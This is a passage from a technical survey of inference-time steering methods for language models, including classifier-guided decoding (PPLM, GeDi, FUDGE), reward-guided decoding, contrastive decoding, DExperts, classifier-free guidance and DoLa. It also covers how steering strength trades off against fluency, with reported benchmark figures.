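On GPT2-large and Gemma 2B, this took about 1.1 times as long per token as ordinary decoding and reduced toxicity more than the sampling and training methods that Weng and colleagues compared it with. The tradeoff is that the classifier is crude. It only multiplies token weights, so it cannot recognise an insult made of individually harmless words.

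### PPLM: gradients from a classifier

The three best-known designs date from 2019 to 2021, and researchers tested them mostly on GPT-2. The results are now outdated, but later methods still use the same ideas.

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, introduced PPLM, which generates each token in four steps:

1. Run the model and compute the log-probability of the attribute.
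2. Work backwards through the network to find how the stored keys and values, the attention data from earlier tokens, should change to raise that log-probability.
3. Take a small step in that direction, with a penalty for KL divergence from the original prediction. Repeat steps 1 to 3 between three and ten times.
4. Compute a new prediction from the altered data, blend it with the original one and sample a token.

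The attribute model can be a list of topic words, scored by their total probability as the next token, or a single-layer classifier. Both evaluate only one token ahead. The penalty and the blending are needed because following the gradient alone soon produces text that the classifier rates highly but no person would write.

Human raters found 47% of steered texts to be on topic, compared with 11% of unsteered ones. Steering lowered the fluency rating from 3.60 to 3.39 out of 5. Sentiment was harder to steer, with accuracy rising from 19% to 40% but fluency falling from 3.54 to 2.79. Best-of-n selection with the same classifier, without steering, achieved 42% with no loss of fluency. Combining steering with ranking reached 74%, with a fluency of 3.29, so for sentiment the gradient updates were worthwhile mainly in combination with selection.

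In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) found that PPLM with ten updates slowed the largest GPT-2 model from 0.06 to 3.1 seconds per token.

### GeDi: language models as the classifier

An ordinary classifier has to run once for every candidate token. GeDi avoids this with a small class-conditional language model, trained on texts that each begin with a label. The model predicts the next token twice, once given the label "positive" and once given "negative", and Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into a classification.

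Suppose the labels are equally likely and the text so far fits both equally well. If "delightful" has a probability of 0.03 under the positive label and 0.01 under the negative one, the probability that the text is positive after adding "delightful" is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75. Two runs of the small model, one for each label, give this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. GeDi also raises the estimates to a power greater than 1, removes some low-scoring tokens, and divides the log-probabilities by the length of the text. Without that division, a long and clearly positive text would have an estimate close to 1 whatever token came next, and the guidance would weaken.

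Krause and colleagues used a model with 345 million parameters to steer one with 1.5 billion, and generation took 0.095 seconds per token. Raters scored toxicity at 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, down from 1.45, and linguistic quality rose slightly. For continuations of book chapters, steering toward positivity raised the positivity score from 3.18 to 3.65 out of 5, and steering away from it lowered the score to 1.98.

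The guide for the book chapters had learned sentiment from film reviews. When it wrote positive text itself, raters thought 61% of the results resembled film reviews, compared with 2% when it only guided the larger model. Words such as "cinematic" are about equally likely under both labels, so their probabilities cancel in the ratio, leaving mostly the difference in sentiment.

### FUDGE: a classifier trained on prefixes

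Yang and Klein train a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will have the attribute. They sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2, labelled each finished text, and cut it into prefixes with the same label. If 27 of 100 texts that share a prefix end up with the attribute, the best prediction for that prefix is 0.27, which estimates the sum over continuations. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues later proved in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) that this kind of training converges, under certain conditions, to a stationary point of the ideal objective. The proof requires the training texts to come from the model that will be steered.

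At each step, FUDGE runs its classifier on the 200 most likely tokens, adds the log of each estimate to the token's log-probability, and samples from the result. The classifier is small, so generating 420 texts of 80 tokens took at most 15 minutes on one GPU, or under 0.03 seconds per token. PPLM took a few hours for the same task.

In paired comparisons, raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, and FUDGE's texts were slightly more fluent. FUDGE completed 44% of the couplets correctly, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for PPLM, although perplexity rose from 44 to 71. In Spanish–English translation, FUDGE raised an automatic formality score from 0.41 to 0.48 without reducing agreement with reference translations. Rewriting finished translations with a separate style model raised formality to 0.97 but cut agreement with the references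 by more than half, because it lost much of the original meaning.

### Where PPLM meets activation addition

PPLM uses a classifier to change the model's internal state, rather than to multiply each token's probability by the classifier's estimate. The network then computes new probabilities from the changed state, much as it does in activation addition.

In a simple case, the two methods coincide. Suppose a logistic classifier with weights v reads a hidden state h and estimates the probability p of the attribute. The gradient of log p with respect to h is (1 − p)v, so one update gives

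h → h + α(1 − p)v

This is activation addition with a probe's weights as the steering vector, scaled by 1 − p, so the push weakens as the predicted probability p of the attribute rises. PPLM is more complicated because its classifier reads the top of the network, while its edits go to the keys and values below. The direction of the edits therefore depends on all the computation in between and changes at every token.

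Where a method intervenes and how it chooses the change are separate design decisions. PPLM intervenes inside the network, as activation addition does, but takes its direction from a classifier that evaluates the current text. It therefore needs full access to the model and inherits the classifier's mistakes.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes even closer to reweighting token scores directly. The method adds a separate vector u to the last hidden state at each position and adjusts these vectors over several rounds of generated answers to increase a reward. No further layers follow, so adding u changes the token scores by exactly Wu, where W is the unembedding matrix. This is still more restricted than direct reweighting, because a vector with a few thousand coordinates cannot produce every possible set of score changes for a much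 larger vocabulary.

To limit side effects, Entesari and colleagues penalise half the variance of the logit changes, weighting each token by its original probability. This penalty is close to the KL divergence for small pushes but can badly underestimate it for large ones. For the earlier push of 2 on token C, it would give 0.16 nats, while the true divergence is 0.39. The method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven comparisons on models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters. However, it generates as many complete answers as best-of-n selection with the same budget and also requires extra computation.

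### From attributes to rewards

Many goals, such as helpfulness, are hard to express as a yes-or-no attribute. A reward model instead gives a text a numerical score, and is usually trained on pairs of answers in which people preferred one. Reward-guided decoding uses this number to score each candidate token. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes versions for general alignment, for individual users' preferences and for faster generation with a draft model.

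As with attributes, the score should reflect how the answer will end. Mudgal and colleagues train a value function to estimate the average final reward if the unsteered model completes the answer from a given point. This average isn't quite the right score for sampling from the tilted distribution over whole answers that reinforcement learning aims for. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. A value function gives both tokens the same score because their average rewards are equal. But the tilted distribution multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward) at λ = 1, which gives an average factor of 2.72 for the first token and 4.19 for the second, so it favours the second.

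In practice, errors in the value function probably matter more. Mudgal and colleagues used versions of it to guide a small PaLM 2 model toward helpful and harmless answers. Guidance at every token improved the answers only slightly. Generating several blocks of tokens, scoring each block and keeping the best worked much better, and larger blocks gave a better trade-off between quality and divergence. Best-of-n selection over complete answers was better still. On pairs of finished answers, the value functions identified the preferred one 63% of the time and the original reward model 71%, so predicting rewards from prefixes had reduced accuracy even when the whole answer was available.

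### Prefixes unlike the training data

Reward models normally learn from complete answers, but per-token guidance applies them to unfinished text. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can fit its training comparisons perfectly and still give arbitrary scores to such text. For example, it could score every prefix 0 and give the correct reward only at the last token, so its guidance would not steer generation until the very end.

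Their remedy resembles FUDGE's. They train the reward model on pairs of prefixes, labelling each prefix by whether the full answer it came from was preferred. In summarisation, this raised the average reward to 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, which uses a reward model trained only on full answers, and 2.2 for best-of-10. In dialogue with Llama-2-7B, best-of-10 did better, scoring 0.17 against −0.88. Scoring ten candidates per token added 47% to the computation in dialogue, where the reward model was about 20 times smaller than the language model, and 430% in summarisation, where the two were closer in size. Best-of-10 adds 900% in both tasks.

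The theorem shows what can happen, but in practice full-text classifiers sometimes work well on fragments. Sitdikov and colleagues applied an ordinary toxicity classifier to the 100 most likely tokens at each step. They then used a different classifier to measure the share of harmless prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. That share fell from 43% to 3%, compared with 11% for GeDi and 40% for PPLM. Perplexity also fell, but the method sampled from only 20 candidates, and the same restriction lowered a competing method's perplexity by more than a third, so the classifier explains only part of the drop.

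Toxicity may be unusually easy to steer because a toxic word can be detected as soon as it appears, while the helpfulness of an answer often depends on text that comes much later. Results in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. On the Qwen3-1.7B base model, ARGS improved the average reward on harmful requests from −6.5 to −3.5 but lowered it on general instructions from 1.8 to −9.6.

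Steering also produces prefixes that the model would seldom write on its own, and stronger guidance produces more of them. A classifier trained on the model's ordinary output is then applied to text unlike its training data. The method favours tokens that the classifier mistakenly scores too high, which can raise the measured reward without improving the text.

This shift doesn't always make guidance fail. FUDGE's training texts contained almost no correct couplets. Yang and Klein trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, each of which was much more common on its own, and added the classifiers' log-probabilities. Mudgal and colleagues moved a value function from one PaLM 2 model to two larger ones without retraining, and block selection still performed about as well as best-of-n.

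### Speed and quality on current models

Hu and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of value-guided decoding, on base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They found that training a value function to predict the final reward from every prefix, as FUDGE does, gave nearly the same value to most tokens. They therefore required only that the average prediction over an answer match its reward. In theory, this doesn't determine the individual values, since many sets of values have the same average. In their tests, though, the new value function gave lower scores to deliberately damaged passages and steered better.

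Steering every token is usually unnecessary and can be harmful. Hu and colleagues applied guidance only where the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, exceeded a threshold. They got the best results by steering 20% to 80% of tokens. When they steered every token, stronger guidance often made answers worse. Sitdikov and colleagues had earlier found that on GPT-2, guiding only the half of steps with the highest entropy worked almost as well as guiding every step. A likely reason is that there is little room for useful change when the model is nearly certain of a token. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large consequences, and this rule would miss them.

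With 20% to 40% of tokens steered, Qwen3 base models matched or exceeded their instruction-tuned counterparts on most benchmarks. Llama 3 base models caught up on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, which Hu and colleagues attribute to weaker fluency. Instruction-tuned models also improved, but by less, since training had already moved them in the same direction. Steering about 20% of tokens typically equalled best-of-8 selection with roughly a quarter of the computation. Steering also requires memory for the value model, but a 4-billion-parameter value model could guide a 14-billion-parameter language model.

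These quality scores come mainly from a reward model in the same series as the one that supplied the training signal, so the two may share biases. A check with GPT-4o on some settings gave the same relative trends.

Other recent work reduces the computation needed to score candidates. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies GeDi's idea of a generative scorer to models that answer questions about images. A small reward model predicts a probability for every possible next token in a single forward pass. The method raises these probabilities to the power λ and multiplies the large model's probabilities by them. This lets developers fine-tune a model with 1 or 7 billion parameters and use it to steer one with 70 billion.

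*SyRuP* (2026) steers a model toward following its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. It attaches a small component that scores how well each candidate token follows those instructions, considering only tokens that are already plausible under the model. It adds to this learned score the difference between the model's logits with the system prompt and with a neutral one, a term that requires no trained classifier.

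## Contrastive decoding between two predictions

Contrastive decoding needs no classifier. It compares two predictions, which can come from two models, one model with two prompts, or two layers of one model. The score rewards whatever distinguishes the two predictions, so the choice of pair determines whether the method steers toward a concept or just toward better text.

### The rule and the plausibility mask

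Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, paired a large model, the expert, with a small one from the same family, the amateur. At each step the method looks for the token w that maximises

log p_expert(w) − log p_amateur(w)

but considers only tokens that pass the plausibility mask:

p_expert(w) ≥ α × (the expert's highest probability for any token)

This α is a cut-off between 0 and 1, not a steering strength as in activation addition. Li and colleagues set it to 0.1.

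The subtraction counters the repetition that comes from always choosing likely text. When GPT-2 XL chose text this way, 71% of its four-token sequences were repeats. Small models produce loops and stock phrases even more readily, and assign them higher probabilities. A repeated phrase therefore often gets an even higher probability from the amateur than from the expert. A fact that only the large model has learned gets a modest probability from the expert and a very low one from the amateur. In tests on Wikipedia text, the average log-probability per token was −0.79 for repetitive text and −3.20 for human text, so likelihood alone strongly favoured the repetition. Subtracting the amateur's log-probability from the expert's reversed the ranking, giving 0.21 for the repetitive text and 0.62 for the human text.

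However, a token can also have a large difference just because the amateur gives it a probability near zero. Suppose the two models give three tokens the probabilities below and spread the remaining probability thinly over many unlikely tokens.

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Difference of logs | Passes the mask at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 | yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | yes |
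| C | 0.02 | 0.001 | 3.00 | no |

The cut-off is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05. C has the largest difference but falls below the cut-off, so B wins. Li and colleagues found that removing the mask ruined the text. In one real example, "NetMessage" would have won without the mask, although the expert gave it a probability of three in a billion.

The mask also preserves obvious choices. After "unic", both models give the ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference is nearly zero and many absurd alternatives would score higher without the mask. At α = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.099, and the alternatives together have a probability of only 0.01, so the mask removes them all. The same happens whenever the expert gives one token a probability above 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

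Once a token has passed the mask, the original rule ignores how likely the expert finds it. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, keep the expert's own prediction in the score, which gives the common form of per-token steering:

log p_expert(w) + λ × (log p_expert(w) − log p_amateur(w))

With λ = 0.5, A and B in the example have probabilities of 0.47 and 0.53. As λ grows, the result approaches that of the original rule.

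### Results on open-ended text

Li and colleagues gave models the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia pages and stories, and had them generate the next 256 tokens. They measured diversity (how rarely short word sequences repeat), coherence (how similar the continuation is in meaning to the prompt) and MAUVE (how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones). MAUVE is near 1 when the two sets are alike.

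Contrastive decoding scored 0.94 on MAUVE and 0.62 on coherence for stories written by the 13-billion-parameter OPT model with a 125-million-parameter amateur. Nucleus sampling, a common method that samples only from the most likely tokens, scored 0.91 and 0.48, but its text was slightly more diverse. Across all settings, human raters preferred contrastive decoding for coherence 2.6 times as often as they preferred nucleus sampling, and for fluency 1.4 times as often. Removing the mask lowered MAUVE from 0.92 to 0.01 for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text.

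The best results came from the largest expert and the smallest amateur. Using the same model in both roles produced highly repetitive text, since there was no contrast to exploit. An amateur larger than the expert also gave poor text. But an amateur can be too weak. A trigram model, which predicts each word from just the two before it, brought MAUVE down to 0.73, because its mistakes are so unlike the expert's that subtracting its predictions doesn't remove the expert's mistakes. The method did worse than ordinary search on summarisation, where even a small model's most likely output is good.

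Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, offer an explanation for the size effect. They divide the amateur's logits by a temperature T before subtracting them. If each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size, the result equals, up to a scale factor, the logits of a larger model that nobody has trained. The size of this hypothetical model is

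(expert size^T / amateur size)^(1/(T−1))

Contrasting an expert of 6.9 billion parameters with an amateur of 70 million would approximate a model of about 680 billion parameters at T = 2 and about 69 billion at T = 3.

Logits do not always follow a straight line. Chang and colleagues give a question whose clues clearly point to "bees". Both models assign "bees" a high probability, but only the expert also assigns a sizable probability to "invertebrates", so the contrast scores "invertebrates" higher. The mask helps only partly, because a less obvious answer can still be plausible enough to pass. Chang and colleagues retrained the amateur so that the subtraction would approximate the probabilities, rather than the logits, of an infinitely large model. On two benchmarks, Pythia 6.9B then matched or beat the perplexity of Pythia 12B.

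Contrastive search, a slightly older method with a confusingly similar name, uses one model and scores each candidate by

(1 − a) × p(w) − a × (highest similarity between w and any earlier token)

where a is a weight, and the similarity compares the model's internal representations of the tokens. In *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022), four raters compared texts from GPT-2 XL on 150 prompts and preferred contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of cases, depending on the type of text. MAUVE ranked the two methods the other way round, at 78% against 91% on Wikipedia text. Su helped to develop contrastive search, and the study is small, but it casts doubt on MAUVE as a guide to what readers like.

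*Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela, 2025) uses several amateurs because one may not share all of the expert's faults. For each token, the method either subtracts the amateurs' average log-probability from the expert's or applies a consensus penalty, which grows with the share of amateurs that rank the token among their top choices. With three amateurs, coherence on news text rose from 0.52 to 0.57 and diversity from 0.65 to 0.69. Raters preferred the result to single-amateur decoding for coherence in 57.6% of comparisons, but for fluency in only 49.1%.

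### Contrasts that point at a concept

Contrasting a large model with a small one favours whatever improves with size, but it also amplifies other differences between them, such as those from their training data. Chang and colleagues point out that if the small model mentions one politician more often than the large model does, the contrast will favour that politician's rival. To steer toward a concept, an operator needs two predictions that differ in little other than that concept.

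DExperts, introduced by Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), builds such a pair by fine-tuning. One copy of a model learns from text with the wanted attribute and becomes the expert p⁺, and another learns from text with the opposite attribute and becomes the anti-expert p⁻. Both then steer a third, unmodified model p:

log p(w) + λ × (log p⁺(w) − log p⁻(w)) − log Z

The method considers only tokens that are likely under p. GeDi also compares two attribute-specific predictions, but converts them into a classification first. By Bayes' rule, if p⁺ and p⁻ were exact, their ratio would be proportional to the odds that the text will have the attribute, P(a | x, w) / (1 − P(a | x, w)). Using odds instead of probabilities makes a large difference when the aim is to avoid something rare. In the earlier example, where the two tokens had toxicity chances of 1% and 20%, Bayes' rule favoured the safer token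 by a factor of only 1.2. The odds of non-toxic text are 99 and 4, so DExperts at λ = 1 would favour the safer token by a factor of about 25.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on toxic and non-toxic online comments and used them to steer GPT-2 Large with λ = 2. They generated 25 continuations for each harmless prompt and measured how often at least one was toxic.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
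|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52% | 25 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 46% | 41 |
| GeDi | 22% | 60 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19% | 52 |
| DExperts, small pair | 12% | 38 |
| DExperts, large pair | 13% | 32 |

The non-toxic expert did little by itself, so most of the effect comes from the contrast. Both fine-tuned models had also learned the style of online comments, which the subtraction largely cancels. With only the anti-expert, the unmodified model replaces p⁺, so the difference includes comment style as well as toxicity. This may be why that version was less fluent. It also turned strongly negative prompts positive in only 4% of continuations, compared with 36% for the full pair.

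The pair can be small and doesn't need access to the main model's internals. Training on about 650 toxic comments was enough to match GeDi. The same approach cut a GPT-3 model's toxicity from 52% to 11%, using only the 100 log-probabilities per step that its developer disclosed.

Sen and colleagues tried something similar by replacing one of their three ordinary amateur models with one trained on informal text. A classifier's formality score for generated encyclopedia text rose from 0.74 to 0.81. Using an amateur trained on toxic text instead raised the score more, to 0.83, so the training data's label was a poor predictor of what the contrast changed. Both amateurs had probably learned a general conversational style.

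Classifier-free guidance needs no fine-tuning at all. It comes from image generation, and Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to text. The same model predicts the next token twice, once with an instruction c and once without it:

log p(w | x) + γ × (log p(w | x, c) − log p(w | x)) − log Z

At γ = 0 the instruction has no effect, and γ = 1 is ordinary prompting. Values above 1 exaggerate the instruction's effect. When the prompted model is the starting point, γ − 1 corresponds to λ. The prediction without the instruction can also use a negative prompt, which describes what to avoid.

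Suppose the instruction is to answer enthusiastically. Without the instruction, the probabilities of "Wow" and "The" as the first word are 0.02 and 0.40. With it, they are 0.10 and 0.20. At γ = 1, "The" is still twice as likely as "Wow". At γ = 1.5, "Wow" is 1.6 times as likely as "The", and at γ = 3 it is 50 times as likely.

Sanchez and colleagues tested this on a small chatbot. They gave it instructions such as writing a sad response, and used its default instructions as the negative prompt. At γ = 3, raters judged that the guided answer followed the instruction better in 75% of comparisons. Relevance to the user's question fell only at γ = 4 and above. On programming tasks, performance fell at a lower γ. A 2-billion-parameter model solved 19.5% of tasks on the first attempt without guidance, 20.9% at γ = 1.5 and 16.5% at γ = 2.

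### Differences of log-probabilities and differences of activations

Classifier-free guidance is closely related to activation addition. Let h₀ and h_c be the final hidden states without and with the instruction, after normalisation. With the unembedding matrix W, the guided logits are

Wh₀ + γ(Wh_c − Wh₀) = W(h₀ + γ(h_c − h₀))

This is activation addition at the end of the network, with h_c − h₀ as the steering vector. Contrastive activation addition instead adds the same averaged difference at a middle layer for every token.

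Guidance recomputes the difference for each token, so the push adapts to the text so far. Shafran and Geva found that the best direction changes with context, which suggests that this adaptation is valuable. Guidance also always favours the tokens that the instruction made more likely, whereas later layers can change the effect of a vector added in the middle. However, guidance requires a second prediction at every step, while adding a stored vector takes almost no extra compute. A contrast of log-probabilities also works between separate models, provided they share a vocabulary. Their hidden states generally have no common coordinates, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

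*Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025) combines the two approaches. It starts from a contrast between layers and adds a direction in activation space that separates following instructions from reciting memorised text.

### Layer contrasts and factual accuracy

Applying the unembedding to an earlier layer's hidden state gives a rough early prediction. DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) subtracts the log-probabilities of this prediction from those of the final one, again with a plausibility mask. At each token, it uses the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. The contrast should amplify factual knowledge, on the assumption that such knowledge enters in the later layers.

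*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of probability on true answers rose from 0.41 to 0.52 for the first Llama 7B model and from 0.37 to 0.52 for Pythia 6.9B. It barely changed for six others and fell for both Qwen 2 models, from 0.63 to 0.46 in the larger one. All these results use each model's best settings. Da Silva and colleagues also found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers usually start to rise at the same layer, so an earlier layer contains little information about which is right.

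One re-evaluation of DoLa attributes part of its original success to a scoring error. The original evaluation added up the differences between the two predictions as if they were log-probabilities, without applying the softmax, which can favour answers for their length. The first Llama model scored 0.64 this way, instead of 0.52 with the softmax applied.

The error also matters for newer work. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) choose the early layer by its attention pattern and report an increase from 0.40 to 0.63 for the same Llama model. But they follow DoLa's original evaluation protocol. For Mistral 7B, they report that standard DoLa raises the score from 0.48 to 0.56, while Da Silva and colleagues found no change. The scoring probably explains much of that difference, and the new method's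 gains should be retested with the softmax. *PruneCD* (2025) replaces the early prediction with one from a copy of the model with some layers removed, and reports more factual output than earlier contrastive methods.

Contrasts between models or prompts can also hurt factual recall. In O'Brien and Lewis's tests, contrasting LLaMA-65B with a small amateur model lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 72.2% to 69.9%. Classifier-free guidance lowered LLaMA-7B's score on the same benchmark from 56.0% to 52.7%. One likely reason for the amateur's effect is that, as with "bees", the contrast penalizes the correct answer when the amateur also gives it a high probability.

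When a document supplied with the question contains the relevant facts, an operator can contrast the model's predictions with and without it. This favours what the document adds over what the model learned in training, so it helps only if the document is correct. Sakai and colleagues describe a 2024 version that adjusts the strength of the contrast according to how much the document reduces the model's uncertainty.

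### Reasoning and the cost of a second prediction

The evidence for reasoning is more favourable. With a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur and λ = 0.5, O'Brien and Lewis raised LLaMA-65B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 51.0% to 56.8%. At λ = 1, accuracy fell to 44.6%, and using a 7-billion-parameter amateur also hurt performance. The steered model copied less from the question. In a sample of 100 problems, it skipped fewer steps and misunderstood fewer questions, but made arithmetic errors on 8% of them instead of 4%. Performance did not consistently improve when the model answered without writing out its reasoning.

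*Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the contrast only where the model is unsure of the next token. The second prediction comes from the same model reading a copy of its own reasoning in which placeholders replace the tokens it was most confident about. On olympiad-style mathematics, this improved the accuracy of Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters by about 3% to 5%. *RAST* (2025) takes the difference between a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning and its base version, and applies it to models of other sizes. This pair is closer to the one in DExperts because it isolates the effect of one kind of training.

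The extra computation and time depend on where the second prediction comes from. O'Brien and Lewis estimate that their small amateur adds 3.25% to the computation, but measured time can increase by much more. Sen and colleagues found that contrastive decoding with one amateur took 2.1 times as long as greedy decoding, and with three amateurs it took 3.7 to 3.9 times as long. Nucleus sampling, which runs no second model, took 1.6 times as long in the same test, so the amateur accounts for only part of the slowdown. *LightReasoner* (2025) adds that the two models must differ greatly in ability, which limits which models can be paired.

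Classifier-free guidance runs the full model twice for every token. An operator could use a model twice the size for the same computation. Sanchez and colleagues compared these two options on nine benchmarks and found no significant difference on five, while each option did better on two of the other four. Guidance takes less memory than the larger model, so it suits operators who are short of memory rather than computing time. Tang and colleagues' method contrasts only some of the tokens, but the model still has to process both the original and the damaged copy and store attention data for each.

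## Steering strength and the loss of fluency

Classifier-free guidance improved a small model's code at γ = 1.5 but worsened it at γ = 2. Activation addition has a similar limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues try to explain it by deriving how a model's predictions change as the steering strength α grows, then check the results on real models.

### What the theory assumes

The results are exact only for a simplified model. Its vocabulary is divided into concepts of equal size that share no tokens. Each context contains tokens from just one concept, and every token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of any other. The model stores a freely adjustable hidden state h for each context, computes its logits as Wh, and has learned the next-token probabilities of its training data perfectly. The steering vector v is the mean difference in h between contexts of the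 target concept and an equal number of other contexts.

Real text breaks these assumptions, since most sentences mix concepts and a trait such as honesty isn't a list of words. When the assumptions do hold, the steered probabilities have an exact form. Let M(w) be the average log-probability of token w over the contexts with the concept, minus its average over the contexts without it. Adding αv multiplies the probability of w by exp(αM(w)), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the common form of per-token steering, with M(w) as the score.

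The tokens A, B and C have original probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose their M values are 0, 1 and 2, and that B and C belong to the target concept.

| α | A | B | C | B and C together | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.335 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 0.494 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.910 | 1.15 |
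| 4 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.950 | 0.998 | 3.94 |

The last column gives the average increase, in nats, on text that follows the original probabilities.

### How predictions change with α

**Most tokens gain probability and then lose it as α increases.** A token gains probability only while its M value is above the average M of the current distribution. Steering keeps raising that average because it moves probability toward tokens with high M. At α = 1 the average reaches 1, which is B's value, so B peaks there and then loses probability to C. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token follows this pattern except those with the highest or lowest M. Some tokens peak at a negative α, so positive steering only lowers their probability. Tokens of the target concept always peak at a higher α than other tokens.

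Moderate steering therefore favours many words that express the concept, while strong steering favours only a few. The peaks also differ between contexts, so no single α is best everywhere.

As steering strength increases, the concept's total probability follows an S-curve. It rises slowly while the concept is very unlikely, then steeply, then slowly again as it nears certainty. An operator who sees no effect at one strength may be just below the steep part. A concept whose tokens have the lowest M values loses probability throughout, and one whose tokens have middling values approaches zero probability at both extremes of steering strength.

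**Cross-entropy grows with the square of α near zero.** For small α, the increase is approximately

½ × Var(M) × α²

where the variance weights each token by its original probability and is averaged over contexts. In the example the variance is 0.424, so the formula gives 0.053 at α = 0.5, close to the true 0.060. At α = 2 it gives 0.85 and the true figure is 1.15.

The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on its training data. A small step in either direction therefore does almost no harm. The variance appears because raising all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Steering does harm when it shifts the logits of tokens to which the model gave high probability by different amounts. Entesari and colleagues penalise essentially the same quantity to limit the side effects of their vectors.

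The theorem is about the average over all training text. Steering can still improve predictions on some of that text, as Turner and colleagues' wedding vector did on sentences about weddings.

**At very large α the prompt stops mattering.** This result covers real transformers. Each layer normalises its input, so the later layers add only a bounded amount to the residual stream, however large α becomes. Eventually αv is much larger than both those additions and the original hidden state. The final normalisation then removes the length, leaving only the direction of v. The logits approach those v alone would produce, whatever the prompt, and cross-entropy levels off because the predictions stop changing.

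### Tests on eleven models

The models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, and included base and instruction-tuned versions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine, usually at a middle layer. They built each steering vector from 500 texts with the concept and 500 without, though using ten of each gave the same patterns.

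Cross-entropy fitted the theory best. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy formed a U-shaped curve around α = 0 and a plateau far from it. The researchers also plotted the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. Most rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout. This plot reveals little about the rest of the vocabulary, because it includes only tokens that end up likely.

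To measure the concept's probability, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, label whether the concept was present. Most curves were S-shaped, with several kinds of exception:

- When they steered early layers, the tokens that came to dominate often had little to do with the concept.
- Abstract concepts such as lying gave messier curves than joy did.
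- At some strengths, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the output degenerated before the concept took hold.
- A dip in one curve for "evil" came largely from the judge's mistakes.

The theory also failed to predict which tokens would dominate at high α when the vector was added at a middle layer. Those tokens generally did not have the most extreme M values, although they did when the vector was added at the last layer. The layers above the intervention, which the simplified model omits, evidently change which tokens a vector promotes.

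Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing α by first finding the strength at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt. The operator then searches below that strength for the value that expresses the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a set limit, such as the 0.5 used by Chalnev and colleagues.

### What successful steering does to the text

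Cross-entropy on existing text measures how well a steered model predicts other people's writing, which is not the same as writing well itself. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, examined the models' own output. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and compared five ways of controlling them:

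- Prompting put a sentence such as "You are an expert of carrots" before the request.
- Fine-tuning trained a small set of added weights on 400 sentences about the concept.
- Contrastive activation addition added a mean-difference vector to the attention outputs.
- Inference-time intervention (ITI) added a direction from a classifier to the attention outputs.
- Linear AcT (Activation Transport) rescaled and shifted the activations so that their distribution matched the one for texts with the concept.

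The first task was to inject one of 60 concepts, such as carrot, kidney or golf, into answers to 100 generic prompts like "Tell a myth". Each combination of concept, method and model produced 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens. A 32-billion-parameter judge model rated each text from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the prompt. The researchers also rated 1,200 of the texts without knowing their origin. Their agreement with the judge, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.78 for the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for relevance.

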